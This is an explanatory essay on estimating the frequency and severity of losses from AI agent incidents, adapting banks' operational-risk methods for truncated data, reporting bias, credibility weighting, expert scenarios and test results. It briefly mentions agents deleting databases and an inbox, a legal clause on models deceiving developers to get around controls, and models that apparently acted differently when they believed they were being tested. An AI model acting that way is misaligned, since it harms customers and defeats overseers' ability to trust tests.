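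Loss data are truncated when a database contains neither the number of losses nor their sizes, and censored when it contains the number but not the sizes. *A Note on the Estimation of the Frequency and Severity Distribution* (Chernobai, Menn and colleagues, 2004) separates the two cases with two thresholds. Losses below the lower threshold are truncated, those between the thresholds are censored, and those above the upper threshold are recorded in full. By this definition, most entries in public lists of AI incidents are censored, and the possible range of each loss is very wide. The PocketOS entry, for example, shows only that a loss occurred and that it was greater than zero.

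### Correcting for a known threshold

Suppose a database contains every loss above a reporting threshold H and none below it. If f is the density of all losses, the density of the recorded ones is

f(x) / (1 − F(H)) for x > H

Dividing by 1 − F(H), the chance that a loss exceeds the threshold, makes the probabilities of the recorded losses add up to one. The analyst fits this conditional density to the records, which gives an estimate of F, and then corrects the frequency. Only a fraction 1 − F(H) of events reach the database, so

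λ = λ_observed / (1 − F(H))

With a constant threshold these two steps can be separate, as *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) shows.

In the Pareto portfolio, with a $10,000 minimum, α = 1.2 and 100 events a year, a threshold of $100,000 leaves 6.3 recorded events a year. The other 94 or so account for 37 percent of the expected annual cost, or $2.2 million of the $6 million. The recorded losses still follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, but starting at $100,000. An analyst who knows this will estimate α correctly on average, find that 1 − F(H) is 0.063, and recover the rate of 100 events a year.

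That last step also depends on the $10,000 minimum, which cannot be estimated from the recorded losses. If the same power law started at $1,000, the 6.3 recorded events would imply about 1,600 events a year and an expected loss of $9.5 million.

*Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) reports that many analysts ignore the missing losses because they believe rare large events determine capital anyway. Ignoring them gives a nearly correct estimate of the once-in-1,000-years loss if the analyst uses the conditional density. The single-loss formula gives $147 million whether it starts from 100 events above $10,000 or from 6.3 events above $100,000.

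The estimates are badly wrong if the analyst treats the records as complete. Fitting the records as if they included every loss above $10,000 gives α of about 0.32, because no recorded loss falls between $10,000 and $100,000 and only a very heavy tail can fit that gap. The mean is then infinite, and the once-in-1,000-years loss is about $8 quadrillion.

The same mistake has the opposite effect on a lognormal curve, because the curve can move its peak upwards and narrow. The earlier lognormal portfolio had σ = 2, an average loss of $60,000 and a true once-in-1,000-years loss of $41 million. With a $10,000 threshold, an analyst who ignored the missing losses would estimate σ at about 1.2 and the once-in-1,000-years loss at $5.4 million. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, tested this "naive" fit over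 a wide range of lognormal cases. The fit understated the 99.9th percentile of annual loss in every practical case, and by more than half when σ was 2 and there were at least ten recorded events a year.

### Why the correction is unstable

For lognormal losses, the correction is uncertain even with the right formula. It depends on F(H), the share of losses below the threshold, which the analyst has to infer from a curve fitted only to losses above it. A lower μ can offset a higher σ in that fit, as at the bank with three possible capital figures, and here the trade-off also changes the estimated number of losses below the threshold.

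The table shows this for the lognormal portfolio with a $10,000 threshold, which leaves about 46 recorded losses a year. The true curve has σ = 2, and the other three curves produce the same number of recorded losses with the same average log size.

| σ | Share of losses below $10,000 | Events a year | Expected annual loss | Once-in-1,000-years loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 35% | 71 | $4.7 million | $15 million |
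| 2.0 (true) | 54% | 100 | $6.0 million | $41 million |
| 2.5 | 73% | 172 | $8.2 million | $120 million |
| 3.0 | 86% | 333 | $11.4 million | $300 million |

One year of records would fit all four about equally well. *Estimating operational risk capital*, a paper in the Journal of Operational Risk, reports a more general form of this problem, in which truncation makes a distribution's parameters more correlated and so makes maximum likelihood estimates less robust.

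Sometimes no best estimate exists. As σ rises and μ falls, the part of a lognormal curve above the threshold approaches a power law. If the recorded losses have a tail at least that heavy, the fit keeps improving as σ grows, so the computer's search never reaches a maximum. In *Estimation of Truncated Data Samples in Operational Risk Modeling*, Ergashev, Pavlikov and colleagues (2016) derived the exact condition under which a best estimate exists. They conclude that a sample that fails this condition does not support the lognormal model, although a small sample of lognormal losses could also fail it by chance.

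Goodness-of-fit tests offer little protection against choosing the wrong curve, because they use only the recorded losses. In *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018) simulated losses from a Burr distribution, which has a power-law tail, and the lognormal passed the Anderson-Darling test in 39 of 50 trials. They suggest rejecting any curve that puts more than half of all losses below the threshold. The rule is a sensible warning, but it would reject the true curve in the table above.

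Some banks avoided the problem with a "shifted" fit, a lognormal that starts at the threshold and ignores everything below it. This fit is much more stable. Luo and colleagues found that, with unlimited data, its estimate stayed mostly within 10 percent of the true 99.9 percent loss when σ was 2, but could be nearly double the true loss when σ was 1. Ergashev and colleagues found that more data reduces the bias of the truncated fit but not of the shifted fit. Cavallo, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Treatment of the data collection threshold in operational risk*, object that such claims of bias assume the true model is truncated. If minor glitches and serious failures have different causes, a single curve may not describe losses on both sides of the threshold, and then the truncated fit is also wrong.

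A stable estimate can still be uncertain. In an example from Luo and colleagues with 62 losses over four years, the shifted fit gave a higher capital figure than the truncated one. Once they allowed for errors in the fitted parameters, the truncated fit gave the higher figure because its parameters were more uncertain. They consider it impractical to fit a distribution when more than 60 percent of the losses are missing, and 94 percent are missing in the Pareto example with a $100,000 threshold.

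A cheaper remedy is to count the small losses without measuring them, which turns truncated data into censored data. If n losses occur and m of them exceed H, the likelihood becomes

F(H)^(n − m) × f(x1) × … × f(xm)

and the count n − m directly constrains the share below the threshold. Hadley and colleagues simulated 14-year records in which 10 percent of losses fell below the threshold. Without the count, their estimates of that share averaged 21 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With it, they averaged 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

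### When publicity depends on size

A newspaper has no fixed threshold. A $100 million failure is more likely to become public than a $100,000 one, but neither is certain to. Suppose the chance that a loss becomes public is 1 percent at $10,000 and rises as x^0.3, so that it reaches 4 percent at $1 million and 16 percent at $100 million. The density of public losses is then proportional to the true density times that chance:

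x^(−α − 1) × x^0.3 = x^(−(α − 0.3) − 1)

A true α of 1.2 looks like 0.9 in the records, so a tail with a finite mean appears to have an infinite one. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because α looks like 0.9 at every threshold. A smaller portfolio with a true α of 0.9 and complete reporting would produce the same records, so no test on those records alone can distinguish the two cases.

The effect on capital depends on where the frequency comes from. Only 1.3 events a year become public in this example, and combining that count with α = 0.9 gives a once-in-1,000-years loss of $30 million, a fifth of the true $147 million. If the analyst learns from another source that there are 100 events a year but keeps the α estimated from press reports, the figure rises to $3.6 billion, so correcting only one of the two errors makes the estimate worse.

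Banks had this problem before they had good data of their own. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) examines two commercial databases of bank losses above $1 million, gathered from news reports, court filings and company disclosures. The median US loss was $6 million in both, and the 95th percentile was $88 million in one and $93 million in the other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both vendors drew on similar news sources and would have missed many of the same losses.

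The percentiles suggest that smaller losses were missing. If the databases had contained every loss above $1 million and the losses followed a power law, each percentile would give the same α. In the first database, the median gives 0.39, the 75th percentile 0.49 and the 95th percentile 0.67. The tail seems to get lighter as losses get larger, which would happen if smaller losses often went unnoticed, though a lognormal distribution could also produce this pattern.

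De Fontnouvelle and colleagues assumed that every loss has its own truncation point, which nobody observes, and that the loss becomes public only if it exceeds that point. Let x be the logarithm of the loss, measured from the $1 million threshold, and let G(x) be the chance that the truncation point lies below x. If losses and truncation points are independent, the density of the public losses is

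f(x)G(x) / ∫ f(x)G(x) dx

They used an exponential distribution for f, which corresponds to a power law for the losses themselves, and justified this choice with extreme value theory. They then estimated the severity and the reporting pattern together.

The study found substantial reporting bias, and correcting for it significantly reduced the estimated capital. The corrected figures were consistent with the $2 billion to $7 billion that some large international banks were then setting aside for operational risk. The study could not establish whether differences between business lines came from the losses or from the reporting. It excluded foreign losses, which were about twice as large in the databases as American ones at the same percentiles, partly because the vendors might have collected them differently.

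The method can separate severity from reporting because G must level off at 1. Above some size, nearly every loss is public, so the largest losses show the true tail. Such complete reporting is plausible for a bank with shareholders and regulators. In the x^0.3 example, however, a loss is certain to become public only at $46 billion, far above any recorded loss, so the method would have little data for separating the two.

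### A fixed threshold or the press

ORX, an association that pools operational loss records from financial firms, avoids most of this guesswork because its members must report every loss above €20,000. Ames and colleagues regard ORX's data as complete, unlike data drawn from press reports. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, an average of about €520,000 per event.

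This completeness takes a lot of administration. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) sets out the rules that ORX members followed at the time. Each quarter they resubmitted their full loss history, which let them correct old records as costs became clearer. Losses with the same underlying cause counted as one event. ORX tested the data before releasing it, and each member had to arrange a yearly independent quality review.

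News reports have one advantage over ORX data, which is that they usually explain what went wrong. ORX removes everything except region, business line and type of event, so a member can't tell whether a similar loss could happen to it. Shevchenko and Peters note that both kinds of external data typically leave out firms that collapsed, and those firms may have had the worst losses.

AI agents have no equivalent of ORX, the consortium through which banks share data on operational losses, and the public databases depend on news reports. Cost may not be the main reason an agent incident makes the news. The OpenClaw inbox deletion became famous because the inbox belonged to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, and the PocketOS incident became famous because the agent took only nine seconds. If news coverage were unrelated to cost, the reported incidents would give the right severity distribution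 and understate only the frequency. Nobody has measured how coverage and cost are related.

Secrecy can also reverse the usual bias, because a company may talk openly about a $50,000 loss but call its lawyers about a $50 million one. A lawsuit that ends in a confidential settlement leaves a censored record, and a settlement before anyone sues leaves no record. If the chance of publicity fell as x^(−0.3), a true α of 1.2 would be estimated as 1.5. With the full 100 events a year, the once-in-1,000-years loss would appear to be $22 million, compared with $3.6 billion if publicity rose at the same rate. An analyst who doesn't know which effect is stronger cannot say whether a tail index estimated from news reports is too high or too low.

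Near misses are the easiest events to conceal, because no customer or insurer has to hear of them. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system.

### Events that arrive late

Some losses are missing only because they have not been reported yet. Anthropic's January 2026 intrusion became public in September, so a count made in August would have left it out. Insurers call such losses "incurred but not reported" and estimate them from past reporting delays.

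Suppose 100 events occur every year and the delay before each one becomes public follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. At the end of the third year, a database would contain 91 events from the first year, 77 from the second and 37 from the third. The recorded count falls by more than half even though the risk is constant. Dividing each year's count by the share expected to have been reported so far (0.37 for the latest year) corrects this if the delays are stable, but there is hardly any history of delays for AI agent incidents from which to estimate that share.

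Larger losses probably take longer to reach the database because they involve investigations and courts. Shevchenko and Peters note that assessing the impact of an operational event can take years. Recent records would then include too few of the large losses that determine the tail of the severity distribution.

### What the new laws will collect

Laws can set rules for which incidents must be reported, rather than leaving the choice to journalists. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover frontier models, those trained with the most computing power. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, once the rules for those systems apply.

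| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Reportable events | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
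| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A purely financial loss therefore has to be enormous before a developer must report it. In the Pareto portfolio, a loss above $1 billion occurs once in 10,000 years, and a market a thousand times as large would have one per decade. To estimate the total number of events from those reports, an analyst would have to multiply by a million, so years without a report would be no evidence that ordinary losses are rare.

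The deception clause, by contrast, covers a model that tricks its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such an event may cause no financial loss. California's sample will therefore contain near misses and disasters, but few of the losses between $10,000 and $1 billion that an insurer would pay for. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor Anthropic's four intrusions seems to meet the definition. New York's reports should arrive sooner but describe mostly the same events, so adding the two states' counts would count many events twice. California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders will learn how many incidents were reported but not how large the losses were.

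Article 73 should produce a larger and more varied sample. It sets no monetary threshold, so each provider must judge whether harm to property is "serious", and one may report a loss that another would not. The reporting threshold is therefore unobserved and varies between providers, like the truncation point that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues describe. The sample also depends on how customers use the system. An agent that wrongly rejects job applicants may fall under the article, while a coding agent that destroys a start-up's database usually will not, whatever the cost. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which may cover some of those cases. None of these laws requires a report to state what the event cost.

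With a lower reporting threshold, one year of reports can cover the range a severity model needs, from ordinary failures to very large ones. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to report major technology incidents, and the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) publish the results in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 such incidents in 2025, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. Nearly 60 percent affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and only one in 100, or a few dozen, affected more than a million transactions. However, the numbers of clients and transactions affected don't measure costs.

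Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US rules for cyber incidents at listed companies, and a shared database in which insurers combine public records with their policyholders' private ones. The simulations by Hadley and colleagues suggest it would also be useful to require developers to report how many smaller incidents they had, without describing any of them. Analysts would then no longer need to infer that number from the shape of a curve.

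## Combining sparse records with expert scenarios and outside losses

A firm that has used AI agents for three years without a severe loss can't set a premium from that record alone. Its observed average is zero, but the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate is about one severe loss. Insurers and banks narrow such ranges by using other firms' losses and experts' judgement. Neither source describes the firm exactly, so the analyst must decide how much weight to give each.

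### Credibility weights

Actuaries call the method for choosing these weights credibility theory. Its basic formula is

estimate = Z × own + (1 − Z) × outside

where "own" is the average in the firm's records, "outside" is a figure from elsewhere, and Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the firm's records grow. Some banks let an expert pick the weight. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, derive it from Bayes' theorem, which combines an initial belief (the prior) with data to give an updated belief (the posterior).

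Let λ be the unknown yearly rate of severe events, and let a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b describe what experts believe about it. Its density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. If the firm then has n events in T years, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to λ^n × e^(−Tλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a + n − 1) × e^(−(b + T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate b + T. Its mean is a credibility formula:

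(a + n)/(b + T) = Z × n/T + (1 − Z) × a/b, with Z = T/(T + b)

The prior counts as much as b years of records containing a events.

Suppose experts expect 0.5 severe events a year and express this as a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 4. This belief is vague, with a 95 percent range of 0.06 to 1.4. Three years without an event lower the estimate to 2/7, or 0.29. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is then 0.68, compared with 1 from the firm's record alone. One event in three years gives an estimate of 3/7, or 0.43. If the experts were ten times as confident, with shape 20 and rate 40, the two estimates would be 0.47 and 0.49, and the firm's experience would hardly matter. Experts therefore need to justify their confidence as well as their best guess.

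A prior also prevents overreaction to bad luck. Shevchenko and Wüthrich imagine an event with a true rate of once in 100 years that happens within two years of a bank starting its records. Based on the records alone, the estimated rate would be once every two years. With a prior of shape 1 and rate 100, the estimate is 2/102 per year, or once in 51 years.

The prior can come from outside records instead of experts. Shevchenko and Wüthrich assume that each firm has its own λ, drawn from a common gamma distribution. The average rate across firms gives a/b, and the variance between firms, after subtracting the variance expected from Poisson chance, gives a/b². If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation between firms is 0.35, the prior again has shape 2 and rate 4. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, b is 50 and a firm's own three years get a weight of 6 percent. Outside records get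 a large weight when firms have similar rates, regardless of the number of firms.

A simpler rule described by Shevchenko and Peters lacks this protection. It weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so a pool of 10,000 losses of the wrong kind gets nearly all the weight because its average has a very low variance. The rule assumes that every estimate is unbiased, an assumption they consider questionable for outside data.

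### Adding a third source

Banks under Basel II had to use their own losses, outside losses and expert opinion together. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk*, combine all three in one formula. Outside data supply the gamma prior, and the firm's own counts update it as before. They then treat an expert's estimate G as another observation, which varies around the true λ with a known typical error. For one expert, the posterior density is proportional to

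λ^(a + n − 1 − κ) × e^(−(b + T)λ − κG/λ)

where κ is larger for more reliable experts. An expert whose typical error is half the true rate has κ = 4.

In their worked example, the industry average is 0.5 events a year and one bank's true rate is 0.6. They simulated 15 years of counts for this bank, and the first four years happened to have no events. The table shows the results of applying their formula to those counts, first with an expert who estimates the bank's rate at 0.7 and then with one who estimates it at 0.4.

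| Years of own data | Own data only | Own and industry | Plus expert saying 0.7 | Plus expert saying 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 (no events) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 15 (10 events) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

After four quiet years, even the overly optimistic expert improves the estimate. This result comes from one simulated history with reasonable experts, so it shows that the method is stable but not how good real experts are.

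The formula also assumes that, given the true rate, the expert's opinion is independent of the bank's own data. This fails if the expert has already seen those data. Suppose a firm had two severe events in four years, and its risk manager bases an estimate of 0.5 a year on them. If the firm enters this opinion as a prior with shape 2 and rate 4 and then adds the records, it counts the same events twice, as four events in eight years. The estimate stays at 0.5, but its standard deviation falls from 0.35 to 0.25 even though the opinion added no information.

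Lambrigger and colleagues concede that real experts' errors are positively related, so adding more experts can't remove all uncertainty. Most people who estimate the risk of coding agents have read about the same few cases of deleted databases, so ten of their estimates may add little more information than one.

The basic model also treats λ as fixed, so old records count as much as new ones. In *Dynamic operational risk*, Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009) let the rates vary from year to year and move together across types of risk.

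### The tail prior lasts longer

The same updating works for the tail index α. If experts' beliefs about α follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, and k losses exceed a threshold u, the new estimate is

(a + k) / (b + ln(X1/u) + … + ln(Xk/u))

A prior with shape *a* carries as much weight as *a* losses above the threshold. In an example from Shevchenko and Wüthrich, an expert expects α to be about 5, with a two-thirds chance that it lies between 4 and 6. This gives a shape of about 23, so the expert's opinion counts as much as about 23 losses above the threshold.

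This example uses the earlier Pareto portfolio, with 100 events a year and a true α of 1.2. The analyst relies only on losses above $1 million to estimate the shape of the tail, and about 0.4 such losses occur each year. Two expert panels disagree about both frequency and severity, and every prior has a shape parameter of 23. The table covers the case where the recorded losses match the true distribution exactly and the analyst knows the rate of losses above $1 million.

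| Records | Events a year (experts said 50 or 200) | Tail index (experts said 0.9 or 1.5) | Once-in-1,000-years loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 or 200 | 0.90 or 1.50 | $770 million or $54 million |
| 10 years | 98 or 101 | 0.93 or 1.45 | $610 million or $63 million |
| 100 years | 100 or 100 | 1.07 or 1.29 | $270 million or $102 million |

Ten years of records nearly resolve the disagreement about frequency, but the disagreement about the tail still changes the capital figure tenfold because only four losses are large enough to inform it. If the power law held from $10,000 upwards, all 1,000 losses could be used to estimate α and the experts' views on it would soon be irrelevant. However, we can't tell from the smaller losses whether the power law holds over that whole range.

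Uncertainty about α by itself also raises the capital figure. With a prior centred on 1.2 that has the weight of 23 losses, averaging over the possible values of α raises the once-in-1,000-years loss from $147 million to about $300 million, because low values of α add more to the loss than high values subtract. Shevchenko and Wüthrich include this effect by drawing new parameters from the posterior for every simulated year.

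A worse problem is that the expected loss is infinite, however many losses are recorded, because a gamma distribution always leaves some chance that α is 1 or less (about one in five for that prior). Shevchenko and Wüthrich avoid this by cutting off the prior at a minimum above 1, but the expected loss is then finite by assumption, and later records cannot change that.

### Scaling and filtering outside losses

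Before using another firm's losses, an analyst has to adjust for that firm's size. For frequency, Shevchenko and Wüthrich multiply λ by a measure of exposure, V, such as the number of transactions. The estimate becomes (a + n)/(b + V), where V is the total exposure over all the years on record. For AI agents, V could be the number of tasks or destructive actions, so a firm that runs more agents would sooner have enough exposure for its own record to carry most of the weight in the estimate.

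Severity is harder to scale. One option is to scale losses in proportion to firm size, so that a $2 million loss at a firm ten times as large as the one being modeled becomes $200,000. If losses instead grow with the square root of size, the right figure is about $630,000. The best measure of size may also differ by type of loss. The cost of a deleted database, for example, depends on what it held and who relied on it, and hardly at all on how many tokens the agent used. Scaling also changes the reporting threshold, so losses that were all reported above the same threshold will have different thresholds depending on firm size.

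Some outside losses could not happen at the firm. Ames and colleagues give the example of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that some banks manipulated. The penalties had reached $5.8 billion by early 2014, and they could drive the capital of even those banks that had never helped to set LIBOR. Banks could filter the anonymised pool only by region and business line, and regulators were sceptical of statistical arguments for removing any other losses. The effect also depended on whether the manipulation was classified as internal fraud or as a bad business practice, since a large loss might leave one category's model unchanged and badly distort another's.

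The complaint is plausible, but Ames and colleagues name no bank and give no amount, and two of them worked for a consultancy that advises banks. A bank that never set LIBOR might have a similar problem it hasn't discovered. If each firm could delete the losses it considered impossible, the pool would lose the unexpected losses that make it valuable. Recording more about each loss, as Ames and colleagues recommend, would at least let firms argue from facts. For AI agents, useful fields would include what the agent had permission to change, whether a person had to approve it, and whether the agent could access the backups.

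Until such a pool exists, insurers have to borrow from losses without agents.

| Outside losses | Agent losses they resemble | Agent losses they cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' processing errors | Wrong payments, orders or prices | The same error at thousands of firms at once |
| Rogue trading | An agent with too much access that keeps acting | Harm without any intent to deceive or profit |
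| Data breaches | Leaked customer records | An agent that breaks into somebody else's systems |
| Outages caused by staff | Deleted databases | Many destructive steps within seconds |
| Claims against professionals | Bad advice, defamation, copied text | One faulty answer repeated to every customer |

Agent incidents most resemble employee errors in the cost of a single event. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Employee errors can't be used to estimate frequency in the same way, because the number of mistakes an employee makes in a year gives little idea of how many an agent would make in a million tasks.

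### Asking experts about large losses

Banks used scenario analysis to make structured guesses about future losses. In workshops, managers and risk specialists reviewed past losses and existing controls, and estimated how often various disasters would occur and what they would cost. Many of them knew little statistics, so the wording of questions mattered. Shevchenko and Peters report that one question operational risk experts understand well is how often a loss of at least a given size occurs.

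Two answers of this kind determine a Pareto tail. Suppose experts expect a loss above $1 million every 2.5 years and one above $10 million every 40 years. The second is ten times larger and 16 times rarer, so α is the base-10 logarithm of 16, or 1.2, and the once-in-1,000-years loss is about $145 million. Few people could explain why they chose 40 years over 25, but an answer of 25 would lower α to 1.0, make the mean infinite, and raise the once-in-1,000-years loss to $400 million. An answer of 100 years would raise α to 1.6 and lower the loss to $42 million.

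Several well-known biases affect experts' estimates. People overestimate the frequency of events they can easily recall, which for AI agents means incidents that made headlines. They stay too close to any number they have just heard, and the ranges they give are usually too narrow. Group discussion can correct misunderstandings but can also pull everyone towards the most senior person's view.

Banks also had a financial interest in low loss estimates. US regulators feared that banks would understate their scenarios and overstate their controls, and bankers widely believed that regulators would let scenarios raise capital requirements but never lower them. Ames and colleagues wanted regulators to review scenarios thoroughly and allow reductions where justified, because scenarios can reflect a new safeguard years before loss records do. An insurer would face the same conflict of interest if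 it asked a vendor how often the vendor's agent might fail.

Evidence on the accuracy of expert estimates is harder to find than advice on how to collect them. In 2013 Shevchenko and Peters found few published studies of expert elicitation for operational risk models. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again privately. They cite earlier research in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate. But accuracy can be measured only when the true answer eventually becomes known, which rarely happens for once-in-40-years losses.

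An insurer could check many such judgements together. If experts assign a once-in-40-years frequency to each of 40 unrelated scenarios, about ten events should occur in a decade. Thirty events would show that the experts had set the frequencies far too low, even though no single scenario had occurred often enough to test its own estimate.

### Borrowed distributions for AI systems

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts with a distribution fitted to a similar process without AI and adds a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

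F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × F_baseline(x) + ε × F_heavy(x)

Experts choose ε and the heavy-tailed part and revise both as data arrive. Perrier illustrates the method with a warehouse business that forecasts demand, picks goods and delivers them. Robots cut the average picking time from 10 units to 8, but they have a 2 percent chance of a delay whose length follows a Pareto distribution.

Perrier simulated a three-stage business in two ways. When correlations linked the stages, automating all three lowered the 95 percent value at risk from 43 to 31 but raised expected shortfall from 50 to 63. When each stage moved between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, full automation raised value at risk from 91 to 167. The estimated effect of full automation on value at risk therefore depends on how the analyst links the stages. Perrier assumed the parameters for illustration, and one defeats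 its purpose because the supposedly extreme forecasting errors average 3.7, while ordinary ones have a standard deviation of 10.

The formula is still useful because it isolates the main unknown, which is how often agents make extreme errors. Suppose human staff make 100 costly errors a year, with exponentially distributed costs averaging $60,000, and the agents that replace them make the same number. Suppose also that a fraction ε of the agents' errors instead have costs that follow a Pareto distribution with a $1 million minimum and α = 1.2. If ε is 0.1 percent, the expected annual loss rises only from $6 million to $6.6 million, and the once-in-1,000-years single loss is about $46 million. If ε is 1 percent, the expected annual loss is $11.9 million and the once-in-1,000-years loss is $316 million. After ten years and 1,000 errors without an extreme one, the 95 percent upper bound on ε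 is still 0.3 percent, which corresponds to a once-in-1,000-years loss of $116 million.

Borrowed baselines suit agents that take over a task with a long record, such as processing invoices. They are of little use for a task that no person did before. A failure that goes unnoticed for months may also resemble neither the baseline nor a sudden disaster.

### Test results in place of loss records

Tests can provide data before losses occur, and Trout and colleagues propose using two kinds for pricing. Performance evaluations measure how often an agent fails at realistic tasks, which gives a rough estimate of frequency. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, shows how much damage it can do, which helps estimate severity. Both apply to the customer's current system, while industry loss records average over many systems, some of them outdated.

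A failure in a test isn't a loss, and failure rates in tests may differ from those in real use. If an agent deletes the wrong files in 4 of 2,000 test runs, the same rate over ten million real tasks would mean 20,000 deletions. The real number could be far lower because testers choose difficult tasks, or higher because real systems contain hazards that nobody thought to test. An insurer could discount the evidence by counting, say, ten test tasks as one real task. Then 100,000 tests without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 real tasks instead of 3 in 100,000. Only later claims can show whether ten was the right discount. Tests are probably more reliable for ranking two similar systems than for estimating the loss rate of either.

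The claim by Trout and colleagues that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity is only partly true. An attack that extracts a customer database proves that a loss of that size is possible, but a failed attack doesn't rule it out, since another team might succeed. The result also depends on what the testers connect to the agent. A test with a dummy database can show that an agent would delete it, but not what the loss would cost, which depends on the real company's backups and contracts. Agents may also behave differently when they believe they are in a test. The models in Anthropic's incidents apparently believed this while attacking real systems.

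### Risk estimates built from steps

SaferAI, a non-profit, breaks a risk into steps and asks experts about each one. The first study, by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, covered one step of a cyberattack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and deploys working malware. The researchers told experts that this step had a 25 percent chance of success without AI. They then presented five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and asked the experts how the chance would change if each task were the hardest that a language model could solve.

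The experts' estimates rose to between 30 and 35 percent for models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to between 40 and 65 percent for a model able to solve all of Cybench. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The 25 percent starting point was itself a judgement by forecasters, and it may have kept the later answers close to it.

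The larger follow-up is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It covers nine kinds of attack and estimates the expected annual damage from each as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first three factors give a frequency, and the fourth gives a severity. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine kinds. AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine kinds. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts' estimates matched the humans' well on probabilities, but were often lower for quantities and less uncertain. Their lower uncertainty doesn't show that they were more accurate,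 because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can find out where they disagree. This caution is sensible because errors can compound when uncertain factors are multiplied. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 9. If a pessimistic expert sets all four three times too high, the product would be 81 times too high.

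These studies concern people who misuse AI, so their figures do not apply to an agent that deletes a customer's data while trying to help. The method could still apply, with different steps. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a year and attempt a destructive action in one of every 10,000. The agent has access to live data in one of every 100 such attempts, and one in 20 of the affected firms has no working backup. Multiplying these figures gives 0.5 severe events a year. This matches the experts' guess at the start of this section, but here tests can estimate the first probability, audits of permissions the second, and recovery drills the third.

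Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. A firm that leaves live data open to its agents may also be careless about backups. If one in four of those firms has no working backup, the rate is 2.5 severe events a year.

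## Losses at many customers from one shared model

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses at many insured parties at once. When many customers rely on the same model, a fault in it can harm them all in the same week. This possibility may barely change an insurer's expected loss, but one such week can bankrupt the insurer.

A Poisson model of loss counts leaves this risk out because it assumes that events occur independently. Parodi, Thrumble and colleagues (*Loss Modelling from First Principles*, 2024) list cases where this assumption fails, including cyber losses after a weakness emerges in an operating system. They consider it easiest to model the dependence as a shock that raises every customer's chance of a loss at the same time, unless the mechanism is clear.

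### What more customers cannot average away

Let q be the probability that a shared fault occurs in a given year. In a year without the fault, the N customers have independent losses with a mean of μ_separate each. In a year with the fault, their losses are still independent of one another, but have a mean of μ_shared each.

The average loss per customer varies for two reasons. Within each kind of year, some customers do worse than expected and others better, and these differences increasingly cancel out as N grows. If one customer's loss has variance σ²_separate in ordinary years and σ²_shared in fault years, they contribute [(1 − q)σ²_separate + qσ²_shared]/N to the variance. The expected loss also jumps between μ_separate and μ_shared, and a quantity that takes one value with probability q and another value otherwise has a variance of q(1 − q) times the squared difference. Together:

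Var(average loss) = [(1 − q)σ²_separate + qσ²_shared]/N + q(1 − q)(μ_shared − μ_separate)²

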